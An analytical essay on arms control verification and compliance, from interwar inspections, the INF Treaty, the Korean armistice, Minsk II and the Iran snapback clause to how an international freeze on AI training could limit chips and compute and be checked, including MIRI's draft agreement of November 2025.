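Britain refused to accept inspection. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain worried about France learning this as well as its enemies. It had promised under the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and ministers worried that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how little Britain had. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American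 defences in the Philippines. The powers never agreed to limit their armies or air forces.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have worked, since Britain and France both thought the Allied inspections of Germany after the First World War had been effective. The two governments may have been too confident, because from the mid-1920s Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union, where the Allied inspectors could not go. France also wanted to stay stronger than Germany, while Germany wanted equality, and safer inspections would not have settled that dispute.

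### The Cold War

American officials understood the trade-off by 1951, when the CIA wrote in an estimate that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare two pairs of later negotiations to see what changed when talks succeeded.

The first pair is the freeze that President Johnson proposed in 1964 and the SALT I agreement of 1972. The United States wanted inspections for the freeze, but its officials feared that inspectors would learn details of American warheads. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, so they limited launchers instead of missiles and did without inspectors.

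Besides the improvement in satellites, the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in number of launchers, and it now kept its military missiles in silos, which made them easier to tell apart from its space rockets. The comparison therefore fits the theory but does not show that better satellites made the difference.

The second pair is the failed and the successful rounds of INF treaty talks. At first the United States demanded inspections anywhere, at any time. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could do with the same right, and joked about them touring a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

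The INF Treaty limited permanent inspectors to one factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, American inspectors used an X-ray device to measure a missile's second stage through its canister, which was enough to tell the permitted SS-25 from the banned SS-20.

The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev objected that inspectors of conventional forces would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the armed forces were mainly hiding incompetence, and that exposing it would embarrass the generals but hardly affect the balance of power.

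This supports the idea that perceived danger matters, but new Soviet leadership seems to be part of the reason the perception changed. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest within a country can make arms control possible. According to CSIS's summary of the book, one path to agreement is for states to hedge against this uncertainty with lightly monitored deals. On the INF treaty, Vaynman suggests that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether domestic pressure had made President Reagan serious about a deal.

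### Three inspections or seven

Governments can also deadlock over a difference in inspections that is too small to affect either side's security much. In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union said mandatory inspections would allow espionage.

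By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering at most three inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and neither would move further. The treaty they signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors a year and one was a test. Seven random inspections would have a 10% chance of reaching the test's location, and three a 4% chance. Inspectors who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would do better with either number. Four more escorted trips would also have given Western spies little extra information.

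Politics explains the deadlock better. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Khrushchev believed American officials had hinted that three inspections would be enough, and he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three on that basis.

Coe and Vaynman list the political scientist Nancy Gallagher among the scholars who consider domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. On this view, whether verification is adequate is a political judgment, because seismologists cannot say what risk of missing a test the Senate should accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspections carried no security risk, each government could accept as many as the other side's most suspicious politicians demanded. That may be true of military risk, but it leaves out the political harm to a leader like Khrushchev of going back to his colleagues to ask for more inspections.

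### Technologies that are easier to inspect

Two features of a technology affect how severe the trade-off is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they cannot do so from a distance, they have to inspect more closely. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. When that use is widespread, inspectors who look at one use will learn about many others.

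| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: satellites were enough | Warships: spies were enough |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accept close inspection | Anti-satellite weapons: no agreement |

Long-range missiles were the easiest to verify by the 1970s, because they stood in silos and had one main military purpose. Nuclear fuel plants are harder, because the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But inspectors who visit one learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so many states have let them in.

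Anti-satellite weapons are at the other extreme. In talks that began in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, because a craft that can dock with a satellite for repairs can also disable it. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that the shuttle was harmless. Close inspection of spacecraft could also have exposed systems that both countries' armed forces used for reconnaissance and navigation. Data centres pose a similar problem, because the same chips can serve military and civilian users.

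Technology is not the only factor. The anti-satellite talks also suffered from worsening relations between the two governments. In 1972 states agreed to ban biological weapons, even though work on them is hard to tell apart from medical research, but they managed this only by leaving out inspections. The Soviet Union then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

### Ways to reveal less

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets an inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through managed access, in which the state and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors will see. The state can remove documents, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing whether a banned substance is present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of searching all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort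 to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

Hosts can also cover equipment, as the CFE treaty allowed. Under the later treaties on long-range missiles, hosts covered the warheads on a missile and inspectors counted the shapes underneath. Covers can also hide violations, and the United States complained that some Russian covers made it hard to confirm the number of warheads.

An instrument can reveal even less if it measures an object but displays only a yes or a no. Engineers call the part that holds back the details an information barrier. The host must be sure that the device contains no hidden recorder, and the inspectors must be sure that the host has not rigged it to display yes every time. Even the simpler X-ray device at Votkinsk caused such a dispute, when the Soviet side claimed that its images were several centimetres larger than the two governments had agreed.

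Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which could confirm that two warheads are identical without revealing how either is built. But inspectors would first need one warhead they knew to be genuine.

Rivals could instead send neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides have to trust the inspectors to report violations and to keep out spies. UNSCOM failed to keep spies out of its inspections in Iraq, which makes it harder to persuade the next government in Iraq's position to accept inspectors.

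Negotiators can also choose to inspect less sensitive places. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman answer that Iran might have rejected a stricter agreement, because visits to its bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

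### Better sensors, better spying

New technology can make agreements easier or harder to reach. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that the effect depends on whether a sensor needs the other side's permission.

Small satellites can photograph a military base whether or not there is an agreement, so using their pictures to check compliance exposes nothing new. By April 2021, nearly 1,000 working satellites of about ten kilograms or less were in orbit, most of them owned by companies and universities. A government can also publish a commercial picture of a violation without revealing what its own spy satellites can do.

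Drones inside another country's airspace could follow mobile missiles better than satellites can, but the host could not easily confirm that a drone had kept to its route or recorded only what the two sides had agreed. Even aircraft with crews and approved cameras caused suspicion under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly over one another's territory. Before the United States left the treaty in November 2020, American critics claimed that Russia was using its flights to study US infrastructure.

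Vaynman expects AI to make agreements less likely overall. AI can search satellite pictures much faster than people can, which helps a state that relies on its own monitoring. But it may also find weaknesses by combining details that look harmless on their own, so a host can no longer be sure what to cover before the inspectors arrive. The inspecting state could try to reassure the host by explaining how its software works, but that would give away its own military secrets.

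## Handling breaches, disputes and exits

A government that suspects a breach has to decide four things: whether the other side broke the terms, whether it meant to, whether the breach matters militarily, and who should respond. Cuba broke the terms when it fell behind schedule in leaving Angola, but nobody thought the delay was worth a response. A state can also break a treaty deliberately and gain almost nothing, as the Soviet Union did when it built a large radar where the treaty didn't allow one.

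American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia left these judgments to the parties. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that the treaties created no independent body to rule on disputes or punish violators. Instead, each treaty had a consultative commission, where officials from both sides could ask questions, compare evidence and propose remedies. Neither side could outvote the other, so a commission could settle a dispute only if both wanted to.

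Negotiators can add other tools, each with its own weakness:

| Tool | Purpose | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consultative commission | Agree on the facts in private | Either side can withhold evidence |
| Challenge inspection | Look at a suspicious place | The host can refuse or delay |
| Graduated response | Answer a small breach with a small penalty | The violator may accept the penalty as a price |
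| Automatic penalty | Punish without a new agreement | Little is left to threaten afterwards |
| Expiry date | Limit how long a bad bargain lasts | A party may simply wait |
| Notice of withdrawal | Allow time to negotiate or prepare | A party can prepare its own build-up |

Notice periods for withdrawal are usually short. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect. When it decided to leave in January 2003, it claimed that it owed only the remaining day.

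International law also allows a state to suspend part of a treaty if the other side has seriously broken it. The United States used this argument in Korea in the 1950s, when it stopped observing the armistice's freeze on weapons but kept the rest of the agreement.

### Korea: the line and the freeze

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 contained both a withdrawal and a freeze. Under the *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), each army had 72 hours to move two kilometres back from an agreed line. Neither side could reinforce its troops in Korea. Each could bring in up to 35,000 soldiers a month, but only to replace others who had left. Each could also replace a worn-out aircraft or gun, but only with one of the same type and effectiveness. Soldiers and weapons had to pass through ten named ports of entry, five on each side, where neutral inspectors would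 check them.

The United Nations Command, the American-led force defending South Korea, asked for unrestricted inspections. North Korea and China refused, and in December 1951 they proposed neutral inspectors who would work only at the ports, according to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023). The Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to supply inspectors, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A separate commission of five officers from each side, with no chairman, was supposed to settle violations by negotiation.

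The drafters provided a remedy for late withdrawals but not for illegal reinforcements. If one side failed without good reason to leave the other's rear areas and coastal islands within ten days, the other side could take any action it thought necessary for security.

In October 1953 the Command accused the northern side of bringing crated aircraft to an airfield near the Chinese border. The inspectors got in after a delay and saw many new combat aircraft. Their hosts said the aircraft had arrived before the armistice, but that the log books were not available. The British government described the episode to parliament in 1954, in Hansard's *UN Commission North Korea Obstruction*. It added that the Polish and Czechoslovak members could block an investigation with a vote of two against two, or prevent an agreed report afterwards. It also published what each side had reported to the inspectors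 by the end of February 1954:

| Reported arrivals | UN Command | North Korea and China |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 2,434 | 0 |
| Weapons | 8,189 | 1 |
| Soldiers | 180,364 | 9,836 |

Britain thought the Chinese force in Korea was at least as large as the UN Command, which made the northern figures hard to believe. But the aircraft were weak proof of a violation. According to a CIA document, about 200 arrived in crates before the armistice and others came in around August 1953. The document also reports that American air commanders had no evidence of a violation until they questioned a defector. The armistice did not list what each side held at the start, so an inspector could not tell whether a jet on an airfield was legal.

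According to Zala and colleagues, North Korea allowed no checks at its ports from February 1954, and security rules also restricted the inspectors in the South. The Czech summary *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission* notes that Czechoslovakia's own internal reports mention false information and poor assistance from North Korea. This is better evidence than the British complaint, because Czechoslovakia was there as North Korea's nominee.

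The Command first responded on 31 May 1956 by suspending the inspectors' work in the South, calling this a "remedial step" that would last as long as the other side was in default, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the decision. The northern side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal of the inspectors if they could still make periodic visits to the South. The Command refused, according to the newspaper report *Expulsion in Korea*. It continued to observe the freeze itself for another year. On 21 June 1957, it announced that the weapons clause no longer bound it until the military balance had been restored and the other side had shown it was willing to comply. North Korea's representative accused the Command of turning the South into "an American base of atomic warfare", according to the US State Department.

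By then, Time's *The End of 13D* reported, the North had more than 500 jet fighters and 25 airfields, and had built railway lines bypassing the inspected ports. The Americans had other reasons to end the freeze. Ockey (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs*, wrote that the Command could no longer replace some of its worn-out equipment like for like because nobody made it any more. The Defense Department also hoped that modern weapons would allow smaller and cheaper South Korean forces, according to the US State Department's *Record of a Meeting, Department of State, Washington, January 18, 1957* (1957). The violations were probably real, but they also gave Washington a legal argument for something it wanted to do anyway. It moved nuclear weapons into South Korea in early 1958 and kept them there until 1991.

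### Why the Korean line held

The Korean demarcation line has lasted more than seventy years, and neither side has launched a large attack to move it since 1953. But there have been many smaller incidents. The United Nations Command's *Report of UNC* (1968) counted 304 in the first eight months of that year and blamed North Korea for all of them.

Part of the explanation is that an army crossing the line would meet enemy soldiers within minutes, and they could shoot back without waiting for a commission to vote. A trainload of aircraft parts could enter North Korea from China without meeting enemy soldiers, and no single shipment seemed worth going to war over. The freeze also became harder to obey as equipment aged, whereas staying behind the line was no harder in 1957 than in 1953.

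Fortna, in *Peace Time*, finds that ceasefires with demilitarized zones, commissions and outside guarantees are less likely to collapse into war. Korea had all of these, including an American defence treaty with the South from 1953. Idomoto and Kang (2025) instead argue that war has not resumed because each side knows roughly how strong the other is and the balance of power is not changing quickly. If they are right, the demilitarized zone helped to prevent accidents, but it was mainly fear of the other army that kept each side from attacking. Ending the freeze may even have strengthened the line, because it let the United States restore a balance it believed was moving against it.

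### Minsk II: violations counted every day

In February 2015 Ukraine, Russia and the Russian-backed separatists of the Donbas signed a second set of ceasefire terms in Minsk. Both sides were to pull back heavy weapons within two weeks and create security zones whose width depended on the weapon's range. The zone was to be 50 kilometres wide for artillery of 100 millimetres or more, 70 for ordinary rocket launchers, and 140 for the longest-range rockets and tactical missiles. Each side would move back half the distance.

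Ukraine measured its withdrawal from the actual front, and the separatists measured theirs from the line agreed in September 2014, which they had since crossed in several places. Where they had advanced ten kilometres, they had to pull their artillery back 35 kilometres from the front, while Ukraine had to pull its artillery back only 25. Ukraine could therefore accept the withdrawal without accepting the separatists' latest gains. But the difference also gave the two sides grounds to dispute Debaltseve, a railway junction on Ukraine's side of the September line. The separatists treated it as theirs, kept attacking after the ceasefire began on 15 February, and took it three days later.

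The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had several hundred unarmed monitors in Ukraine. They patrolled by car, flew drones, mounted cameras near the front and visited the sites where each side was supposed to store its withdrawn weapons. The mission asked both sides for full inventories, withdrawal routes and destinations, but received incomplete answers. Monitors could record the weapons they found in storage and notice on a later visit that some had gone, but they could not work out what share of all the heavy weapons had ever been withdrawn.

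The monitors also needed permission to move, which the separatists refused far more often than the government did. In October 2018 the mission lost a long-range drone that had been following a convoy at night near the Russian border. France and Germany said the evidence suggested that Russia and the separatists were responsible.

Even so, the mission counted about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017, about 300,000 in 2019 and about 135,000 in 2020, when a stricter ceasefire took effect in July. It counted each explosion or burst of fire separately, so one battle could produce many violations. The mission published its findings almost daily, including the types and locations of weapons on the wrong side of the withdrawal lines. It had no power to punish anyone, and Russia could block a stronger mandate because the OSCE decides by consensus. A joint centre of Ukrainian and Russian officers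 was supposed to deal with incidents on the spot, but Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017.

In 2016 the parties tried a smaller withdrawal. Both sides would pull soldiers as well as weapons back from the front in three areas, each only a few square kilometres. Gunfire kept delaying the withdrawal from one of them, at Zolote in Luhansk, until 29 October 2019, when both sides began to leave and the OSCE confirmed it, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported. Russia had made the pullback a condition for a summit between Presidents Zelensky and Putin, so Ukraine had a clear incentive to complete it.

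The area was small enough to check easily, but the withdrawal faced strong opposition within Ukraine. Thousands of people protested against what they called surrender, and nationalist groups sent their own members to Zolote to stop the army from leaving. Zelensky went there to argue with them. The summit took place in December, and the leaders agreed on withdrawals from three more areas by the end of March 2020, but the parties missed that deadline.

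Throughout, Ukraine and Russia had a larger dispute over which steps had to come first. The Minsk terms gave Ukraine control of its border with Russia only after local elections in the separatist areas and a wider political settlement. Ukraine argued that free elections were impossible while Russian forces were there and the border was open. Russia answered that Ukraine had signed the text and had to grant the areas special status first. Each could therefore blame its own failure to act on the other's. Putin recognised the two separatist republics as states on 21 February 2022 and invaded three days later. Russia then blocked the renewal of the OSCE mission, which ended that March.

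### A radar and a missile

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which accompanied the 1972 freeze on launchers, allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. Koch and colleagues note that its receiver building was about 270 feet tall, yet the United States took a year or more to find it.

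The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. Former Soviet officials later said it was meant to close a gap in early warning. Building at a legal site farther north, at Norilsk, would have been very expensive because of the permafrost, and the officials expected Washington to treat the site they chose as a technical violation. American agencies all agreed that the radar broke the treaty but disagreed about how useful it would be for missile defence. Podvig and Woolf think it was unsuitable for that purpose. They also point out that the accusation helped the Reagan administration defend its own missile defence programme, which was also incompatible with the treaty.

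The two governments argued for six years. In 1985 the Soviet side offered to stop construction if the United States stopped modernising radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1988 it first offered to remove the equipment if Washington promised not to leave the treaty, then offered to turn the site into an international space centre. The Americans refused each offer and demanded that the radar come down. They also warned that the Senate might not approve START, a treaty being negotiated to cut long-range weapons, while the radar stood. Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted that the radar was a "clear violation".

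The dispute over the INF Treaty also began with an American accusation and a Russian denial. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States raised its concern with Russia in 2013 and went public in 2014, but it did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. It did not explain the alleged violation until November 2018, when it said Russia had tested the missile twice in different ways. The first test was beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. The second was to a shorter range from a mobile ground launcher, which would have made the missile illegal if it was the same one.

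Russia insisted that the missile in the long-range tests was not the 9M729. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers in Moscow what it said was the 9M729 and its container, and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The United States stayed away because looking at a missile on a stand cannot show how far it flies. Podvig and Woolf consider the American case convincing but note that the United States never gave its evidence to Russia or the public, though it shared some with NATO allies. It may have wanted to protect its intelligence sources. The INF inspections had ended in 2001 and had never covered this kind of question. Russia made its own accusations, mainly that American interceptor launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

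| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| What made it illegal | Its location and direction | The range of an earlier test |
| Could outsiders see this? | Yes | Only with secret intelligence |
| Did both sides agree on the facts? | Largely | No |
| First raised in the treaty's commission | Within months | After about three years |
| What the accused side wanted | A new treaty with the United States | Little that depended on settling the dispute |

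The dispute over the radar was easier to resolve partly because nobody could dispute its location. Three members of the US Congress visited in 1987 and confirmed that its position broke the treaty, and Soviet officials in the commission had to concede that it would be poor at tracking satellites. The remedy was also easy to check, since anyone with a satellite could watch the building come down.

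Although the facts were clear, the dispute lasted six years. Koch and colleagues suspect that the Soviet Union might have held out longer without Gorbachev, who wanted arms treaties for his own reasons. In 2014 Moscow was less interested in new agreements and had complained about the INF Treaty before. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Obama administration in effect required Russia to admit the violation before discussing how to correct it. A government that wants to keep a treaty might do better to let the violator fix the problem without admitting to it.

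Another case supports the view that politics mattered more than evidence. START, signed in 1991, prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24, although the two missiles were essentially identical. The new designation arguably mattered more than the Krasnoyarsk radar, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have deployed, but the United States chose not to object. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the new launchers with paint and attach a red box to the missile containers so that inspectors could tell them apart.

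### Iran: a penalty that nobody could veto

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran replaced the interim freeze of 2013 and lifted UN sanctions in return for long-term limits. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the limits, Russia or China would veto new sanctions in the Security Council. The negotiators solved this with a clause known as snapback, which reversed the vote. Once a party to the agreement complained of a serious failure to meet commitments, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the sanctions relief. If it passed none, the old sanctions returned. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and no member could use its veto to protect Iran.

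The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, openly and in stages. In 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback clause, but most of the Council replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, while the agreement's limit was 3.67%. That month Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

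Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, with little time left before it was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to talks with Washington. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the relief, so the resolution failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

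The clause worked as its drafters intended, but it did not restore compliance. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to carry out the sanctions, and the clause gave no way to force them. The IAEA visited some undamaged sites that autumn, but not the bombed enrichment plants, and it could not confirm where the 60% uranium was. When the IAEA's board demanded an account of that uranium in November, Iran declared the Cairo arrangement over. The Europeans had already used their strongest penalty, so they had little left to offer or threaten to get inspectors in.

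### Does detection deter without a response?

Suppose a state would gain 10 from a violation and lose 30 if the other side punished it. If it is certain to be caught but has only a 10% chance of being punished, its expected loss is 3, which is less than the gain, so it still has reason to cheat. To deter it, the chance of punishment has to exceed one in three.

The planners of the Krasnoyarsk radar could not have hoped to hide such a large building, but they seem to have expected a mild reaction. In the Donbas, soldiers fired in view of cameras even though the OSCE would publish its findings the next day. By contrast, when Britain and France threatened in 1920 to occupy more German territory, Germany quickly met most of their demands on the size of its army. Koch and colleagues found that the fear of detection and response had some effect in Germany and Iraq, but never enough to ensure full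 compliance. They concede that their sample is skewed, because all four of their cases involve violations. A state that considered cheating and decided against it would leave much less evidence.

An agreed response may not be enough either. Iran knew what the snapback clause would do and still exceeded the limits for six years. But American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran stood to lose, and the Europeans hesitated to use a penalty that would probably end the agreement. A penalty deters best if the other side is willing to use it and the violator still has benefits to protect. Schelling's argument for small threats applies here, although each smaller penalty would have needed its own protection from a veto.

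In most of these cases, governments had early warning and time to respond. In Korea and the Donbas, the parties withheld log books and inventories long before the monitoring collapsed. An agreement could treat missing records as a breach, with a modest penalty such as a delayed payment or an extra inspection. This would be easier to apply than a rule requiring proof of hidden weapons, but it would punish honest mistakes unless the parties had time to correct them.

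Koch and colleagues advise governments to decide before signing which violations are likely and how to answer them, and to let the other side know they have done so. Their example suggests that predicting violations is difficult. When the United States signed the ABM Treaty, it thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to build an illegal early-warning radar, because the violation would almost certainly be detected.

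## What an AI freeze would limit and how it could be checked

Arms inspectors have mostly checked objects that stay in one place or move slowly. AI chips are objects of this kind, but AI also depends on data, algorithms and finished models, which people can copy. An AI chip is a processor designed to do many simple calculations at once, and the largest data centres hold more than 100,000 of them. In a training run, a developer uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to fit a model to data. The finished model is a file of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further.

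The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Developers write the totals as powers of ten, so a run of 10^25 FLOP is ten times as large as one of 10^24.

### Choosing what to limit

Negotiators could limit chips, the size of training runs, certain kinds of research, how people use finished models, or AI in weapons.

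| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would look for | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Deliveries, data centres and electricity use | Better algorithms, and any use of the chips a state already has |
| Training compute | Long jobs running on many chips | Better algorithms, and heavier use of finished models |
| Kinds of research | What researchers are working on | Larger runs with known methods |
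| Deployment | Records of users' requests and the answers | Building stronger models and keeping them in reserve |
| AI in weapons | Devices, their software and their logs | The same models in planning, intelligence and cyberattacks |

Rules tied to chips are the easiest to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that inspectors can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical. A crude rule might restrict only how a data centre connects its chips. Training currently needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for users but would struggle to train large ones. Inspectors could check the cables without learning what the chips were doing, but the rule would also slow harmless work. A finer rule would ban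 only oversized training runs, but inspectors would need to know much more about each job to enforce it.

Deployment is generally harder to regulate than training, according to Harack and colleagues. The same request to find flaws in software might come from a company that wants to fix them or from a criminal. A few requests might also be enough to help someone build a weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of use, including private conversations and military work. Research can be even harder to observe, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new method.

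### Why a withdrawal transfers badly

When the Soviet Union shipped 42 missiles out of Cuba, a missile on a ship's deck could no longer be on the island. Surrendering an AI model's weights gives no such assurance, because they can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. A state could hand over the disk, or delete the file in front of inspectors, and keep a copy anywhere else.

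A state could instead keep the weights in a few guarded buildings from the day it trains the model, and let inspectors check that no large file leaves. Harack and colleagues suggest this as a way to control what happens to a model after training. This method comes too late for models that are already widespread. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many.

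Chips, however, can only be in one place at a time. If a state moves 10,000 chips from a private site to a monitored one, the private site loses its ability to train large models. The nearest AI equivalent of a withdrawal is therefore to move chips into declared facilities, or into a third country that could seize them if their owner broke the agreement.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

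The most detailed proposal for a freeze comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods. Many researchers think the danger is smaller, but governments worried about other things, such as an arms race, could use many of the same limits and checks.

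The text, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition open to other states. It divides training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
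| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

To get approval, a developer would show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. This requirement would protect each country against secret advances by the other, but it would also let each block the other's permitted work. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

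The ceiling is below what developers had already reached. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. States could keep using such models but could not train new ones of that size, so the draft is stricter than a freeze on the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

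Hardware is measured in units of the H100, a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to find these groups, move them if necessary, and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies could still own their chips, and the owner of a small group could use it remotely after it moved to a larger site.

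Smaller groups of chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They therefore mention an alternative in which states declare the largest sites within ten days and the next largest over the following month, but this would give a state planning to cheat more time to hide its smaller groups.

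The draft also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on better AI chips. A research office would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. It would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them. They concede that governments might miss a few people working on a very different approach to AI.

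States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could rent monitored chips in member states. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as aggression. A member that wanted to leave would give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a departing state has to give much less notice and can keep its reactors.

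The provision on challenge inspections may be the weakest. Members could request visits to suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each visit, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. In Korea, a commission split two against two had caused similar trouble. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies and see everything the coalition collects.

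### How quickly a run reaches the limit

Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and a training run achieves 40% of that speed. The time needed is

time in seconds = FLOP in the run / (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

For 10,000 chips and a run of 10^25 FLOP, this gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 chips the same run takes about 290 days.

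| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years |

These times determine how often inspectors must check. Nitze's standard requires them to discover a violation early enough for the other side to respond. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP and a response took two weeks, inspectors would have about 15 days to notice a banned run on 10,000 chips. Monthly visits could miss it. Under MIRI's limit, the same chips would finish in three days, which is why the draft calls for continuous monitoring at declared sites.

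Visits alone would also miss a training run that developers pause when inspectors arrive. Developers routinely save a model partway through training, so they could run something harmless during the visit and resume training the next day. Inspectors therefore need records of what the chips did between visits.

The last row of the table shows why MIRI leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate two years instead of five because they assume the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and achieve 50% of their top speed. By either estimate, cheating with one such group would be slow. A hundred groups working together would need only weeks, so the draft also restricts research on training across scattered sites.

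### A fixed limit loosens as algorithms improve

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve after one year what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began, and after three years what took 27 × 10^24. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to divide the limit by three every year.

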